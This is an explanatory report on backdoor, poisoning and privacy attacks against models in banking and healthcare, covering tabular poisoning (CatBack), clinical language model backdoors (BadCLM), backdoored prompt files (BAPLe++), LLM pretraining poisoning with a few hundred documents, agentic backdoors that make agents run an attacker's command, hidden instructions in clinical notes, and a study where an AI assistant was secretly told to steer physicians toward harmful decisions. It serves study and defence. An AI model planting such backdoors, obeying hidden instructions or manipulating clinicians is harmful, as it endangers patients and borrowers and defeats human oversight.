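The 2022 paper suggested some defences. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that Snoogle had used them and followed the agreed procedure. This would suit a bank that only needs Snoogle's computers, but it is much harder if the bank is also paying for Snoogle's expertise, because there is no agreed procedure to check.

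Another option is to add random noise to each application several times and average the model's answers. The noise has to be larger than the change Snoogle makes, and if Snoogle knows how much noise to expect, it can design a trigger that still works. The method also works poorly on tables, because a bank can shift an income by a few hundred pounds but has no equivalent small change for an occupation.

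Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to hand washing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of the possible sums wrong. To add x and y, a user can choose a random number u and have the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. Even if the program gets x + y wrong, it is now computing random sums, most of which it gets right. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

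The same idea works for a model that gives numerical scores if the true scores are close to a weighted sum of the inputs. A program runs the model on random applications related to Carol's, rather than on hers, and calculates her score from the results. Each random application looks typical, so it is unlikely to set off the backdoor. The program does not need the weights, and the method works even if the backdoor is impossible to detect.

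The method requires the real relationship between applications and outcomes to be simple. The researchers prove results for weighted sums, polynomials and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees. If loan repayment followed such a rule, the bank might be able to learn it from its own records without hiring Snoogle. The method is still useful if it needs less data or computing than training a new model. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in real systems.

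### Poisoning a table with plausible values

Snoogle controls the whole training process. Someone who can only tamper with the training records faces a different problem, because it is much harder to put a trigger in a row of a bank's table than in a photograph. An attacker can make a pixel slightly darker, but can't slightly change a category such as marital status. The order of the columns has no meaning, so a table has no equivalent of a small patch in the corner of an image. A few columns may also affect the model's answer far more than the others. And the values have to be believable, since a basic check would reject a customer aged 212. The attack by Pleiter and colleagues on loan records worked well, but it used a value outside the normal range.

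Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, describe an attack that keeps every value within its normal range and can use categories as well as numbers. It first converts each category to a number according to how common it is:

r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is the number of rows with that category, and c_max is the number with the most common category in the column. Suppose a table lists 601 employees, 301 self-employed people and one student. "Employee" becomes 0, "self-employed" becomes 0.5 and "student" becomes 1. If two categories are equally common, the program adds a tiny amount to one of their values to keep them distinct.

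Once every column contains numbers, the attacker trains a clean model and calculates a single set of changes, one for each column, that pushes rows towards the chosen answer. The calculation also favours values that are common in the table. The attacker applies the changes to a small share of the rows and relabels them with the chosen answer, capping any number that would leave its normal range and moving any converted category to the nearest real one. The attacker then turns the categories back into words and releases the table, which looks ordinary.

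Each value is valid on its own, but the method does not check that the values make sense together, so it could produce a row for a 17-year-old with a doctorate. Standard software for finding unusual rows still did badly. On a census table with 520 poisoned rows, one program flagged 520 rows, none of which were poisoned.

Tajalli and colleagues used five public datasets, covering census incomes, a bank's marketing campaign, forest cover, credit-card fraud and particle physics. They attacked three neural networks designed for tables (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. With 1% of the rows poisoned, the attack success rate was above 90% in most cases, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The attacker can't calculate the changes directly on decision trees, so the researchers calculated them on TabNet and used the result to poison XGBoost's training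 data, which worked about as well. Banks that use decision trees are therefore vulnerable to this attack, even though attacks that edit neurons don't work on decision trees.

The researchers also uploaded poisoned tables to Vertex AI, Google's commercial service for training models. The attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on all five datasets, and the service gave no warning.

CatBack needs some of the real records, unlike the data-free attack on a census model by Lv and colleagues. When the attacker had only a tenth of the records, the success rate stayed above 99% on the credit-card fraud data but fell to between 52% and 83% on the bank's marketing data, depending on the model. Keeping records private gives some protection against this attack, at least when the dataset is small.

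### The credit-card models and the detectors

The credit-card dataset has 284,807 transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. All 30 of its columns are numbers, so the method for handling categories did not affect these results. The table shows the results of poisoning 2% of the rows to make the model predict "fraud". Both detectors raise an alarm at a score above 2.

| Model | Accuracy, clean and backdoored | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse score | Beatrix score |
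|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 99.95% → 99.95% | 99.98% | 0.67 | −0.39 |
| SAINT | 99.94% → 99.94% | 99.87% | 0.67 | −9.21 |
| TabNet | 99.87% → 96.93% | 95.15% | 0.66 | −0.39 |
| XGBoost | 99.95% → 99.96% | 99.97% | Not tested | Not tested |

A model that labelled every payment legitimate would be about 99.8% accurate, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence that these models detect fraud. TabNet's 96.93% may be a misprint, because it scored 99.93% with both fewer and more poisoned rows.

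A backdoor that makes honest payments look fraudulent could ruin a shop's business or overwhelm a bank's investigators, but a thief would want fraudulent payments to look legitimate. Tajalli and colleagues also tested this second kind of backdoor and report success rates above 99.8%. These rates are hard to interpret because a clean model also classifies almost every payment as legitimate, so they are impressive only if all the triggered payments were frauds.

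Neither detector raised an alarm, but this is weak evidence that CatBack is hard to detect. Neural Cleanse measures the size of the change needed to move inputs into each class. A class's score is the distance between its size and the median size, divided by the median of those distances and by a standard factor of 1.4826. If two classes have sizes of 10 and 90, the median is 50 and both sizes are 40 away from it, so each class scores 40 / (40 × 1.4826), or 0.6745. Sizes of 49 and 51 would give the same score. With only two classes, both sizes are always equally far from the median, so the score can never reach 2, the threshold for an alarm.

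The published scores fit this explanation. Every two-class neural network that Tajalli and colleagues tested with Neural Cleanse scored below 0.7, whether or not it had a backdoor, and most scored almost exactly 0.6745. Beatrix compares patterns of activity inside the network for each class and reports the logarithm of a similarly scaled score. It gave most of the two-class models a score of −0.39, which is the logarithm of 0.6745, so it probably has the same problem. Neither result is good evidence that a bank's model is free of backdoors if the model answers only "approve" or "refuse".

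The forest data has seven classes, so it is a fairer test, but Neural Cleanse still missed the backdoors. The highest score for a backdoored model was 1.52, while one clean model scored 1.91.

Repair worked better in one case. The researchers deleted 90% of the neurons in certain layers and trained the models a little further. On the credit-card data, this reduced the attack's success rate against FT-Transformer to 0.15%, but the attack still succeeded 91% of the time against SAINT. Both models remained 99.95% accurate. A bank with enough clean records could try this, though it would need to know the trigger to confirm that the backdoor was gone.

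### Joint training between institutions

A single bank may see too little fraud to train a good detector, while the law or commercial rivalry stops it from pooling records with other banks. Federated learning lets institutions train a model together without sharing their records. The usual form suits banks that hold the same kinds of information about different customers. Each bank trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changes in the weights to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes and sends back an updated model, and the process repeats.

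A second form, vertical federated learning, lets institutions that hold different columns of data on the same customers train a model together without showing each other those columns. For example, a bank may know who repaid their loans while an online shop knows what the same people buy. They first match their customer lists, often with a method that hides the names of people who appear in only one. The shop's part of the model turns each customer's purchases into a short list of numbers, and the bank's part combines these with its own information to predict repayment. The bank then sends the shop's software the adjustments to its numbers that would reduce the error.

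The partners can't check each other's records, because the arrangement is meant to keep them private. A dishonest partner can poison its own data or send altered updates. The coordinator could look for unusual updates, but individual updates can reveal information about customers, so some systems encrypt them and let the coordinator see only the total. Honest updates also differ because banks have different customers, so an unusual update isn't necessarily an attack.

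Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, describe backdoors in both forms that could affect credit approval or fraud screening. Those in the vertical form include "clean-label" attacks, which leave the labels unchanged. The shop in our example does not have the repayment labels, but it could still plant a backdoor by adding an unusual pattern to its own columns for customers it believes are good borrowers. The bank's correct labels would then teach the model to associate the pattern with repayment.

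The shop could later add the same pattern to the record of any customer who paid for it. The customer would fill in the bank's form honestly, and the bank's staff would find nothing wrong with it, because the trigger would be in columns they had never seen. The shop could therefore present a trigger more easily than Snoogle could.

In the usual form of joint training, several dishonest partners can each plant part of a trigger. Tajalli and colleagues mention an earlier attack that did this, DBA, which set six fields in a public loan dataset to values above their normal maximum. A range check would catch such values in a shared table, but in joint training each partner has to check its own records, and the dishonest ones won't. A bank can still check new applications for out-of-range values before running the model on them, but this wouldn't stop a trigger like CatBack's, which stays within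 the normal range.

### What a thief would gain

Human review may not help much if staff see only the cases that the model flags as suspicious. In the 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, a tax office uses a model to choose which returns a person should examine. If a backdoor makes the model mark a fraudulent return as honest, the examiner won't see it. A bank whose staff review refusals but not approvals would have the same problem. Zeng and colleagues note that financial models often trigger further automatic steps, with few chances for a person to intervene. A bank could have staff review a random sample of approvals, but they would need to check the income and address against outside evidence, because a doctored application may look normal.

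Limiting the size of loans the model can approve by itself reduces how much an attacker can steal with each use of the backdoor. If the limit were £5,000, Snoogle's customers would need at least 200 loans to steal £1 million, and each borrower would have to give the bank an identity and an account to pay into. Someone who wanted only one loan would find it simpler to lie about their income. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker who can use it many times or sell it, but each sale adds another person who could report it.

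The bank also has time to discover the backdoor after it approves the loans. If many borrowers default soon after approval, investigators can rerun their applications with the amounts rounded and the addresses rewritten. An honest approval should rarely depend on a few pence, but almost any change to a signature makes it invalid, so it no longer triggers the backdoor. The proof of undetectability doesn't rule out this test, because the bank now has applications that contain the trigger. However, Goldwasser and colleagues say that Snoogle could make the signature survive small changes, so the bank might have to try larger ones. If investigators found the checker in the weights, they could use its public key to find every past application with a valid signature, and so identify Snoogle's customers. Investigators have less time with card fraud, because a thief may have spent the money before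 they start.

Investigators may also be able to work out the trigger rule from past cases. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker poisoned can learn it the same way. The experiments used language models, and the proof does not cover Snoogle's signature or its tampered random numbers. A bank might also have to suffer many frauds before it had enough examples, since poisoning 1% of the credit-card dataset would take about 2,800 rows.

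Routine retraining may remove a backdoor before anyone discovers it. Tajalli and colleagues simulated a change in the population by altering a quarter of the columns in their census and forest data, then retrained the models. The attack's success rate fell to 19% and 24% against TabNet but stayed above 91% against SAINT.

Snoogle and the tax office are invented examples, and Tajalli and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves on public data. These examples show what an attacker could do, but they aren't evidence of how often anyone has done it to a bank. Real cases would be hard to count because a bank that lost money this way might record the loss as ordinary bad debt.

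## Clinical language and imaging models with planted backdoors

Hospitals often assemble a model from parts made by different people, which increases the number of potential attackers. A hospital might take a language model trained on public text, adapt it with a file from a contractor and train it further on its own records. Some backdoor attacks require access to the finished model's weights, but someone who can influence one of these parts may be able to plant a backdoor without seeing the others.

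### BadCLM: a death predictor trained on hospital notes

In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models that use clinical notes from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a release of the Boston records that PhysioNet distributes. The training set covered 14,068 visits, 1,852 of which ended in death. The researchers fine-tuned four existing language models, including ClinicalBERT, on a mixture of ordinary notes and poisoned notes, in which they had inserted a trigger and changed the recorded outcome.

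Lyu and colleagues also changed the training procedure. A language model's attention mechanism, which weighs how words affect each other, consists of many units called heads. The researchers picked some heads at random and added a term to the training objective that rewarded attention to the trigger in those heads. The other heads worked as usual.

The trigger produced the wrong prediction 88% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers measured performance on clean notes with the AUC, the chance that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The backdoor changed the AUC by at most 0.01 in three models, and the fourth model's AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.86. Lyu and colleagues do not say what share of the notes they poisoned, so their results do not show how many notes an attacker would have to alter.

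The success rate is also hard to interpret when the attacker wants to hide deaths. Only 359 of the 3,107 visits in the test set ended in death, so a program that always predicted survival would be right 88.4% of the time. When the researchers trained ClinicalBERT to predict survival for dying patients whose notes contained the trigger, it did so in 90.3% of cases, and it was right about 89.5% of ordinary notes. A model with that accuracy could still miss 91% of deaths without the trigger, so the backdoor may have added very little.

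The opposite attack, which made the model predict death for survivors, had the same success rate and is much better evidence that the backdoor worked. The model was right about 89.1% of ordinary notes, so without the trigger it could have wrongly predicted death for at most 12% of survivors. The backdoor must account for most of the remaining wrong death predictions in the attack.

BadCLM requires control of the fine-tuning, so it suits a dishonest contractor or someone who posts a finished model for others to use. A doctor who only writes notes can put a trigger in them, but he usually can't change the hospital's record of who died, which supplies the labels. Lyu's dissertation tests the same attention technique on film reviews. With 1% of the reviews poisoned, a simple trigger without the technique worked 99.9% of the time if the attacker could change the labels and 21.8% of the time if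 he couldn't. Adding the technique raised both figures to 100%. The film reviews were much shorter and simpler than hospital notes, so the exact figures may not carry over.

Models that write text are vulnerable too. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes two attacks on BioGPT, a biomedical language model. One poisons the training examples and the other edits the model's weights. The researchers attacked the original model and a version fine-tuned on breast cancer notes. They found no difference between the answers of the poisoned and clean models apart from the words the attacker had planted.

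### BAPLe++: a backdoor in a learned prompt

Some medical imaging models diagnose by matching images with text. One half of the model turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for a short text naming each possible diagnosis. The model chooses the diagnosis whose numbers are most similar to the X-ray's. Its accuracy depends on how the text is worded, and finding good wording by hand is unreliable.

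In prompt learning, a program replaces the wording around each diagnosis with a short series of numbers, which don't have to correspond to real words. It adjusts these numbers, without changing the model's weights, until the model matches the training images with the right diagnoses. This takes little computing power and few labelled images, and the result is a small file that hospitals can easily share.

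In 2024, Hanif and colleagues introduced BAPLe, an attack that hides a backdoor in a prompt file. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, describe two ways such a file could reach a hospital. The hospital might send labelled images to a service provider and get the file back, or it might download the file from a public site such as Hugging Face. In either case, checking the model's weights would not reveal the backdoor, and the developer's signature would still be valid, because the attacker doesn't change the weights.

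The attacker trains the prompt and a faint noise pattern together so that the prompt leads to the right diagnosis on ordinary pictures and the attacker's chosen diagnosis on pictures with the trigger. The noise changes each pixel by at most about 3% of its range, which is too little to see. But Khan and colleagues also added a small patch to each triggered picture, so the complete trigger was visible.

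They tested the attack on four models and six collections of chest X-rays and tissue images, with 32 training images per diagnosis and 5% of the data poisoned. They paired each model with three of the collections. The trigger worked more than 95% of the time in ten of the twelve pairings, and 82% of the time in the worst. Accuracy on images without the trigger was mostly within three percentage points of an unpoisoned prompt's. The main exception was MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, whose accuracy on X-rays from MIMIC was 47.2% with the backdoor and 58.5% without it. A hospital that tested the model on a few hundred labelled X-rays would probably notice a difference that large.

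Khan and colleagues then used the prompt and trigger made for one model, unchanged, on another. A backdoor made for MedCLIP worked almost as well on BioMedCLIP, a more general medical model, where its success rate fell by less than ten points. Backdoors made for BioMedCLIP were much weaker on MedCLIP. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, two models for tissue images, the result depended on the images. On images from the digestive system, the backdoor was nearly as effective, but accuracy on clean images changed substantially. A hospital that tests a borrowed prompt might therefore reject it for poor accuracy without suspecting a backdoor.

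### Repairing the prompt

The researchers also propose a defence called DePLe, which trains a new prompt on clean pictures and uses the suspect one as an example of what to avoid. The program makes this quantity as small as it can:

L = L_clean − L_distance

L_clean measures how badly the new prompt does on the clean pictures. L_distance measures how much the model's representations of the diagnosis descriptions differ between the new prompt and the suspect prompt. Subtracting L_distance pushes the new prompt away from the suspect one. The hospital doesn't need to know what the trigger is, or even whether there is one.

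The table gives the best and worst results for each model.

| Model | Pictures | Attack success, before and after repair | Clean accuracy, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | Chest X-rays (Covid) | 99.6% → 5.1% | 81.3% → 83.3% |
| MedCLIP | Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 99.5% → 33.4% | 61.0% → 68.0% |
| BioMedCLIP | Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 99.9% → 30.8% | 63.6% → 57.7% |
| BioMedCLIP | Chest X-rays (Covid) | 100% → 54.4% | 84.1% → 83.4% |
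| PLIP | Colorectal tissue | 98.2% → 21.2% | 87.8% → 94.3% |
| PLIP | Cell nuclei from many cancers | 96.4% → 46.6% | 83.4% → 83.7% |
| QuiltNet | Cell nuclei from many cancers | 90.5% → 51.6% | 81.0% → 86.9% |
| QuiltNet | Colorectal tissue | 95.5% → 66.6% | 89.3% → 96.2% |

DePLe usually did better than blurring, compressing or otherwise altering each image before the model processed it. But the trigger still worked more than half the time in four of the twelve pairings, too often for a hospital to consider the prompt safe.

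The trigger still sometimes works after the repair, which is surprising because the new prompt has learned only from clean pictures and the frozen model has no backdoor. The noise may mislead the model by itself, since the attacker designed it using the same frozen weights. Some of the remaining successes may also be ordinary mistakes that happen to match the attacker's choice. Khan and colleagues could have tested this by trying the trigger on a prompt that had never been poisoned, but they treat the success rate as undefined for such prompts.

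That test would also show whether DePLe stops the attack better than discarding the prompt and training a new one. Both DePLe and ordinary prompt learning need a small set of labelled images, so a hospital that has them can train its own prompt without the service provider. The suspect prompt does seem somewhat useful, because the accuracy gains on colorectal tissue disappeared when the researchers trained without it.

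### Medical misinformation in public text

Most language models learn first from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker can add to that collection by publishing something online and waiting for developers to copy it. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how this could affect medical answers in a study published by *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. In a simulated attack, they planted false medical information in a popular training collection, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of the study.

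The collection was the Pile, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the study's main result. When the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, harmful content increased by 4.8%. They needed 2,000 fake articles, which cost $5 to generate.

This is poisoning without a backdoor, because there is no trigger. Anyone who asks about vaccines might get a false answer, so a careful tester has a better chance of finding the problem. However, NYU Langone reports that the most popular public benchmarks for medical language models failed to detect the poisoned ones. The team also built a filter that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

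### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share an attacker controls, which made large models look safer because 0.1% of a very large collection is more text than most attackers could plant.

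Researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each containing an ordinary opening, a trigger and then gibberish. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, making the models produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

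Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text. The trigger's rarity probably helps too, because the model can't learn a different response to a string from clean text that never contains it. Training data does contain many true claims about vaccines, which counteract false ones, so 250 documents might not be enough to spread medical misinformation.

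The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a hospital does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. A hospital network therefore shouldn't assume that a large pool of honest records will dilute a few hundred bad ones from a dishonest member.

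Teaching a model to output gibberish is easy, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may need more poisoned documents. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and safe. When they continued training one model on clean text, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German slowly weakened.

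Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both of these points a year later in a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for three models, then turned the models into software agents using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of tasks for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters and is small by current standards. Clean training therefore did not remove the backdoor, and the larger models were more vulnerable.

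The attacker in that experiment needed far more text, about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack on the largest model sometimes worked with about 500,000 tokens, but much less often. Models that learn from other kinds of data may also be harder to poison. *Poisoning the Genome*, a 2026 study of two models trained on DNA sequences, found no sign of a backdoor until poisoned sequences made up about 0.35% of the training data.

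### What private records do not protect

Keeping patients' records private would not have stopped the attacks on public text, because none of them used patient records. It also would not stop BAPLe if the hospital downloaded its prompt from a public site. The same is true of a backdoor in a downloaded adapter, a small file of extra weights that people share to adapt a model to a task.

A secure research environment has a similar gap, because its checks are mainly meant to stop patient information from getting out. If researchers are allowed to bring models in, as at UK LLC, a model that already has a backdoor may keep it through training on the protected notes.

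Hospitals can reduce the risk by recording where each model, prompt and adapter came from, checking signatures and training small parts in-house. They can't do much about the public text a language model was trained on, because the model's developer chose it, often without publishing a list. They can also scan a model for backdoors, but Microsoft's scanner wouldn't work on BadCLM's models, which output a prediction and no text.

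### Getting a trigger into a record or scan

Lyu and colleagues' triggers were short strings of letters that could pass for abbreviations in a doctor's note. Hospital staff could type one in, and an outsider might get one into the record through a referral letter or a patient's message if the hospital's software copies such text. But anyone who can write in a patient's notes can also do harm more simply, for example by recording a false symptom.

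In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used missing values in patient records as the backdoor trigger for another death predictor based on MIMIC-III. Medical records always have gaps, because doctors order different tests for different patients, so such a trigger would look natural. Somebody could produce it by leaving out measurements. It could also occur by chance, which might harm a patient the attacker had not targeted or lead the hospital to discover the backdoor.

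Putting a trigger in a scan is harder. The attacker must add BAPLe's noise pattern to the digital image after the scan, which requires access to the hospital's image store or image-processing software. Routine processing may also damage the pattern. In Khan and colleagues' tests on Covid X-rays, heavy compression reduced the attack's success rate to 55% for MedCLIP but only to 88% for BioMedCLIP.

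An attacker with access to the image store could swap two patients' scans without a backdoor. The advantage of a backdoor is that the scan still looks right, but a radiologist who examines it can therefore still make the right diagnosis. The danger is greatest when the model is used without a radiologist or to choose which scans a radiologist reads first.

An attacker may not need to poison a language model that follows instructions. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 article on how health systems should manage these models, points out that hidden instructions in a web page or clinical note can change a model's behaviour. It describes this as a more pressing risk than poisoning for many systems that retrieve documents or act for the user. Someone who can put a trigger in a note can usually put instructions there too. BadCLM's models only output a risk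 of death, so such instructions would not work on them.

### Would a doctor notice?

Intensive care staff see their patients constantly, so a falsely low predicted risk of death would often conflict with what they saw. The prediction would do more damage if the hospital used it to decide who got a bed or an urgent review, because patients ranked as low risk would get less attention.

Doctors may be worse at catching bad advice from a model they can talk to. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians make decisions about anonymised cases with an AI assistant. They secretly instructed the assistant to steer each physician towards correct decisions in some cases and harmful ones in others. The share of harmful decisions was 2% when the assistant gave honest advice and 49% when it gave misleading advice.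 Clinical experience gave no clear protection, and only two physicians reported suspecting manipulation.

The assistant in this experiment had no backdoor, and the physicians had no patient to examine, though examining one might have made them more cautious. But they saw the misleading version repeatedly, while a doctor using a backdoored model might see one wrong answer among hundreds of good ones and have even less reason to become suspicious. Hospitals could ask doctors to write down their own assessment before they see the model's, at least for decisions that are hard to reverse. Any disagreement would then be on record even if the doctor later changed their mind.

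## The 2026 audit of what medical models reveal about individual patients

Membership inference is the usual way to measure whether a model reveals whose records it was trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) first applied the method to machine-learning models. The main clue is the model's confidence in its answers, which tends to be slightly higher for records it was trained on.

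High confidence alone is weak evidence that a model trained on a particular record. If a model is 95% sure that an X-ray shows pneumonia, it may have trained on that X-ray, or the pneumonia may be obvious. Better attacks therefore estimate how confident the model would have been without that X-ray in its training data.

### Comparing models trained with and without one record

Suppose an attacker has a woman's chest X-ray and can query a hospital's pneumonia model. He trains a set of reference models on similar X-rays and includes hers in the training data for half of them. The models trained on her X-ray are typically about 95% confident in the right diagnosis for it, and the others about 88%. He then estimates how likely the hospital model's confidence on her X-ray would be in each group, and divides the likelihood for the first group by the likelihood for the second. A high ratio suggests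 that the hospital trained its model on her X-ray.

How well this works for a particular record depends on how far apart the two groups are:

θ = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and spread of the confidence among models trained with the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for models trained without it. The formula uses ln(p/(1 − p)) in place of the raw confidence p because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve. Φ turns the result into a probability. The score θ is the chance that a model trained with the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. A score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance, and 1 means it always works.

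In the example, the two averages become about 2.9 and 2.0. θ is about 0.75 if the spread in each group is 1, and about 0.99 if the spread is 0.3. A small rise in confidence can therefore expose a patient if confidence in her record otherwise varies little from model to model.

### Near-perfect success against a few patients

Most earlier audits attacked a single model and averaged the results over all its records. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, June 2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues calculated a score for each patient. For each of seven datasets, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients so they could compare models trained with and without any given patient. The datasets were two collections of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, eye scans, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records.

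Averaged over a whole dataset, the attacks did little better than guessing, but every dataset had a small group of highly vulnerable patients, and the attack was almost perfect against some of them. Knolle and colleagues had taken steps to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely, so careless training doesn't explain the result.

The audit gave each patient the score of her highest-scoring record, because recognising one record is enough to show that she was in the data. This makes patients with many images look more vulnerable, since they have more chances of a high score. In a follow-up on chest X-rays, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) found that most of the apparent effect of having many images disappeared when they used each patient's average score instead. They also shuffled the membership labels to see what scores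 chance would produce. Only 1% of patients then scored above about 0.61, so taking the highest score can't by itself produce scores close to 1.

Larger models exposed more patients. On the skin photographs, the share of patients with a score of at least 0.95 rose from zero with the smallest model to one in 10,000, then one in 1,000, and finally one in ten. The last two models had the same design, but the final one used images 128 pixels wide instead of 64, so the sharper images may account for the biggest jump. Knolle and colleagues, however, present the whole increase as an effect of model capacity. The more revealing models were also better at diagnosis, so a hospital can't avoid the problem just by rejecting models that diagnose poorly.

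### Why unusual patients are easier to find

Knolle and colleagues examined the most vulnerable 1% of records. In the emergency data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared in this group more than twice as often as in the full dataset. Black patients appeared 31% more often and cancer patients 18% more often. In the mammogram data, mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as in the full dataset, even though the models had learned only to predict breast density.

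Small groups were generally over-represented, though group size explained only part of the pattern. A model can learn what a typical healthy mammogram looks like from thousands of women, but to do well on a rare kind, it has to rely on a few examples, so removing one makes a noticeable difference.

Askari and Golnari also tested whether models expose patients because they pick up age, sex and race. They trained small classifiers on the output of existing image models and found that it did contain this information. But how clearly a model registered a patient's demographics was a very weak predictor of how vulnerable she was, and removing much of the information did not reduce the leak. Having many findings, or rare ones, was a better predictor, though these features still left most of the differences between patients unexplained.

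The audit also found that stopping training early reduced the risk. The classifier that leaked the most had gone through the training data 30 times, and an attack that wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members correctly identified 12.6% of members. When training stopped after five passes, the attack identified 2.5%, and the classifier was just as good at diagnosis. Both figures may be higher than usual because the underlying image model had seen some of the same X-rays in its own training. On another dataset and image model, stopping early slightly reduced accuracy.

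### What the attacker needs, and what he learns

*Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a summary from Knolle's university, TUM, lists three requirements for an attack. The attacker needs access to the model, a record of the person he is interested in, and his own model trained on the same kind of data. He doesn't need the target model's weights, and one query about the record may be enough.

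An attacker can meet the third requirement without training any models. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models, one trained on images from Stanford and one on images from Boston. Their only reference was a third public model, trained on the Spanish PadChest collection. The attack scored 0.61 and 0.65 on average. However, the non-members for the Stanford model were Boston patients, and vice versa, so the attack may partly have recognised the hospital rather than the individual X-ray. Knolle and colleagues point out that a real attacker would also face differences of this kind.

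The attacker may not need the complete record. Some emergency patients remained highly vulnerable when the attacker had only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. Some heart patients also remained highly vulnerable when the attacker had only one of the 12 signals in their electrocardiogram. An employer or relative might know some of this, but a stranger would probably have to steal it.

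An attacker who already has a patient's record may learn little from finding out that it was in a broad dataset. The danger is greatest when everyone in the data has the same disease, as at the HIV clinic mentioned earlier. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Finding someone's blood test in that model's training set would reveal that they have cancer, even though the test results alone may not.

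Most of the seven datasets cover broader groups, such as emergency patients and women having mammograms, so the audit did not directly test the situation where detecting membership would do the most harm. It is still strong evidence that attackers can detect membership.

### How often the attacker would be right

The value of an attack also depends on what share of the people the attacker tests were in the training data. Suppose an attacker has records for 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 (1%) were in the training set, and the attack flags 10% of members and 0.1% of non-members. It flags 100 members and 99 non-members, so about half of the people it flags were in the training set.

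The same attack would be correct about 9% of the time if only one person in 1,000 was a member, and 99% of the time if half were. An attacker who has stolen the files of the clinic that supplied the training data can therefore identify members much more reliably than one with a random sample of the population. A wrong identification can also cause harm, because an insurer who believes that someone has had cancer may raise her premium whether or not it is true.

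The 10% in this example is an average, and the attack works much better on vulnerable patients. If the two bell curves are equally wide, an attacker who accepts a 0.1% false alarm rate would correctly identify a member with a score of 0.95 about 22% of the time, and one with a score of 0.99 about 58% of the time. If 1% of the candidates were members, identifications at those scores would be right about 69% and 85% of the time. TUM says the researchers could link some patients to the models with nearly 100% certainty, but a score of 0.95 gives much less certainty than that when members are rare.

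### An audit that found almost nothing

In November 2026, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues reported a much more reassuring result in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a model on the records of 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the Boston hospital data. Like Foresight, the model predicts the next event in a patient's history, so an attacker could give it the beginning of someone's history and see whether it fills in the rest.

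The researchers tested whether the model was more likely to reveal depression in patients from its training data. They chose 300 of those patients and 300 others, all with a recorded diagnosis of depression. For each one, they gave the model just enough of the history to distinguish that person from everybody in the training data, left out the diagnosis and generated 20 continuations. At the point in training when the model predicted new patients best, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the others, so the model had no advantage with patients it had seen.

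The comparison with unseen patients is essential, because a good model should often guess right. If a history includes antidepressants, a model can predict depression from medical knowledge alone. Stibbe and colleagues also had the model reconstruct 100 events from the middle of patients' histories. It did better when given more of the history, both for patients in its training data and for unseen patients. The largest gap between the two groups was 0.7 percentage points.

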